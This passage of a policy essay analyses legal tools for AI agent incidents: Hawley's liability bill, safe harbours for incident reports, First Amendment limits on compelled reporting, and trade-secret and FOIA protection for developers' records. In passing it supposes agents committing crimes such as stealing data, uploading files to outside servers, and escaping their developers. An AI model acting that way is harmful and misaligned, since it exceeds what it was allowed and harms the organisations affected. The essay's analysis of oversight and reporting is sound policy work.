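Senator Hawley would rather make companies pay for the damage their agents cause. The bill he announced on 29 September would make developers liable for agents they design recklessly and users liable for those they deploy recklessly. MeriTalk reports that it would also increase criminal penalties. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of criminal conduct and failed to create reasonable safeguards. A user who knowingly deployed an agent and let it commit crimes, such as stealing data, could also face charges.

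Hawley argued that AI is a product, and that if a company makes it recklessly and it shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. He predicted that developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train models if they knew they would be liable. He also objected to executives who warn that AI is out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm it may do.

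Hawley's argument is a serious objection to broad safe harbours for incident reports, though he did not discuss them in the remarks MeriTalk reported. If a developer could escape liability just by reporting, Hugging Face would bear the cost of an attack it did nothing to cause, and the developer would have less reason to spend money on preventing the next one. Lawsuits can also uncover information, since a judge can order a company to produce internal messages that it would not put in a report. But much of that evidence stays secret because most cases settle and courts often restrict the use of confidential documents.

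The bill could make developers more reluctant to report near-misses. To convict a company, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew what its agents could do, and a report of an earlier near-miss would be strong evidence. A developer that had looked carefully for warning signs could therefore be easier to prosecute than one that had not. Courts could reduce this unfairness by treating failure to monitor a powerful agent as reckless.

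Congress could combine liability with a narrow safe harbour, as it did in the law on critical infrastructure. A developer would still be liable for reckless design, and a court could still see its logs, but its report to the government could not be used as evidence against it. Hawley's emphasis on recklessness makes this combination easier, because a company that reported promptly and stopped its agents could cite those actions in its defence.

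### The First Amendment

A developer might also argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. A rule requiring a company to report the time and place of a crash would be easy to defend on that basis.

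Laws that require companies to give opinions are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the state was forcing them to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material. It held that the First Amendment applied even though the companies would have given those reports to the state in confidence.

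An incident report can contain both facts, such as that an agent uploaded a file to a certain server at 3pm, and judgements, such as how close the agent came to causing a catastrophe. California's SB 53 requires some of both, because a developer must explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A court would probably be more tolerant of this requirement than of those in the social media cases, since the judgement concerns the safety of the company's own product and has little to do with politics. Legislators could still reduce the legal risk by requiring the facts and letting the regulator assess the danger.

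### Trade secrets and public records

Trade secret law limits what the government can publish more than what it can demand. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. It owes nothing if the company knew when it submitted the data that the agency might disclose it. A reporting law should therefore specify in advance which parts of a report the government may publish.

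The name of an affected organisation and the date of a break-in are unlikely to be trade secrets. An agent's reasoning, its instructions and the way its developer rewarded it in training may be trade secrets, and investigators need these details to explain why it misbehaved. If a law kept only those details confidential, the public could still learn that an incident had happened and who was harmed.

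The federal Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if the company customarily and actually keeps it private, at least if the agency has assured the company of confidentiality. The agency does not have to show that disclosure would substantially harm the company. Most of a developer's incident records would qualify.

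A dispute over nuclear safety reports suggests how a request for these records might end. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an institute to study safety problems, and it voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in confidence. Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for copies. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them, partly because the institute might otherwise stop sharing them. CAISI could make the same argument about a developer's voluntary report on an escaped agent. This exemption from public disclosure does not apply to Congress, so a committee could still ask CAISI for the report.
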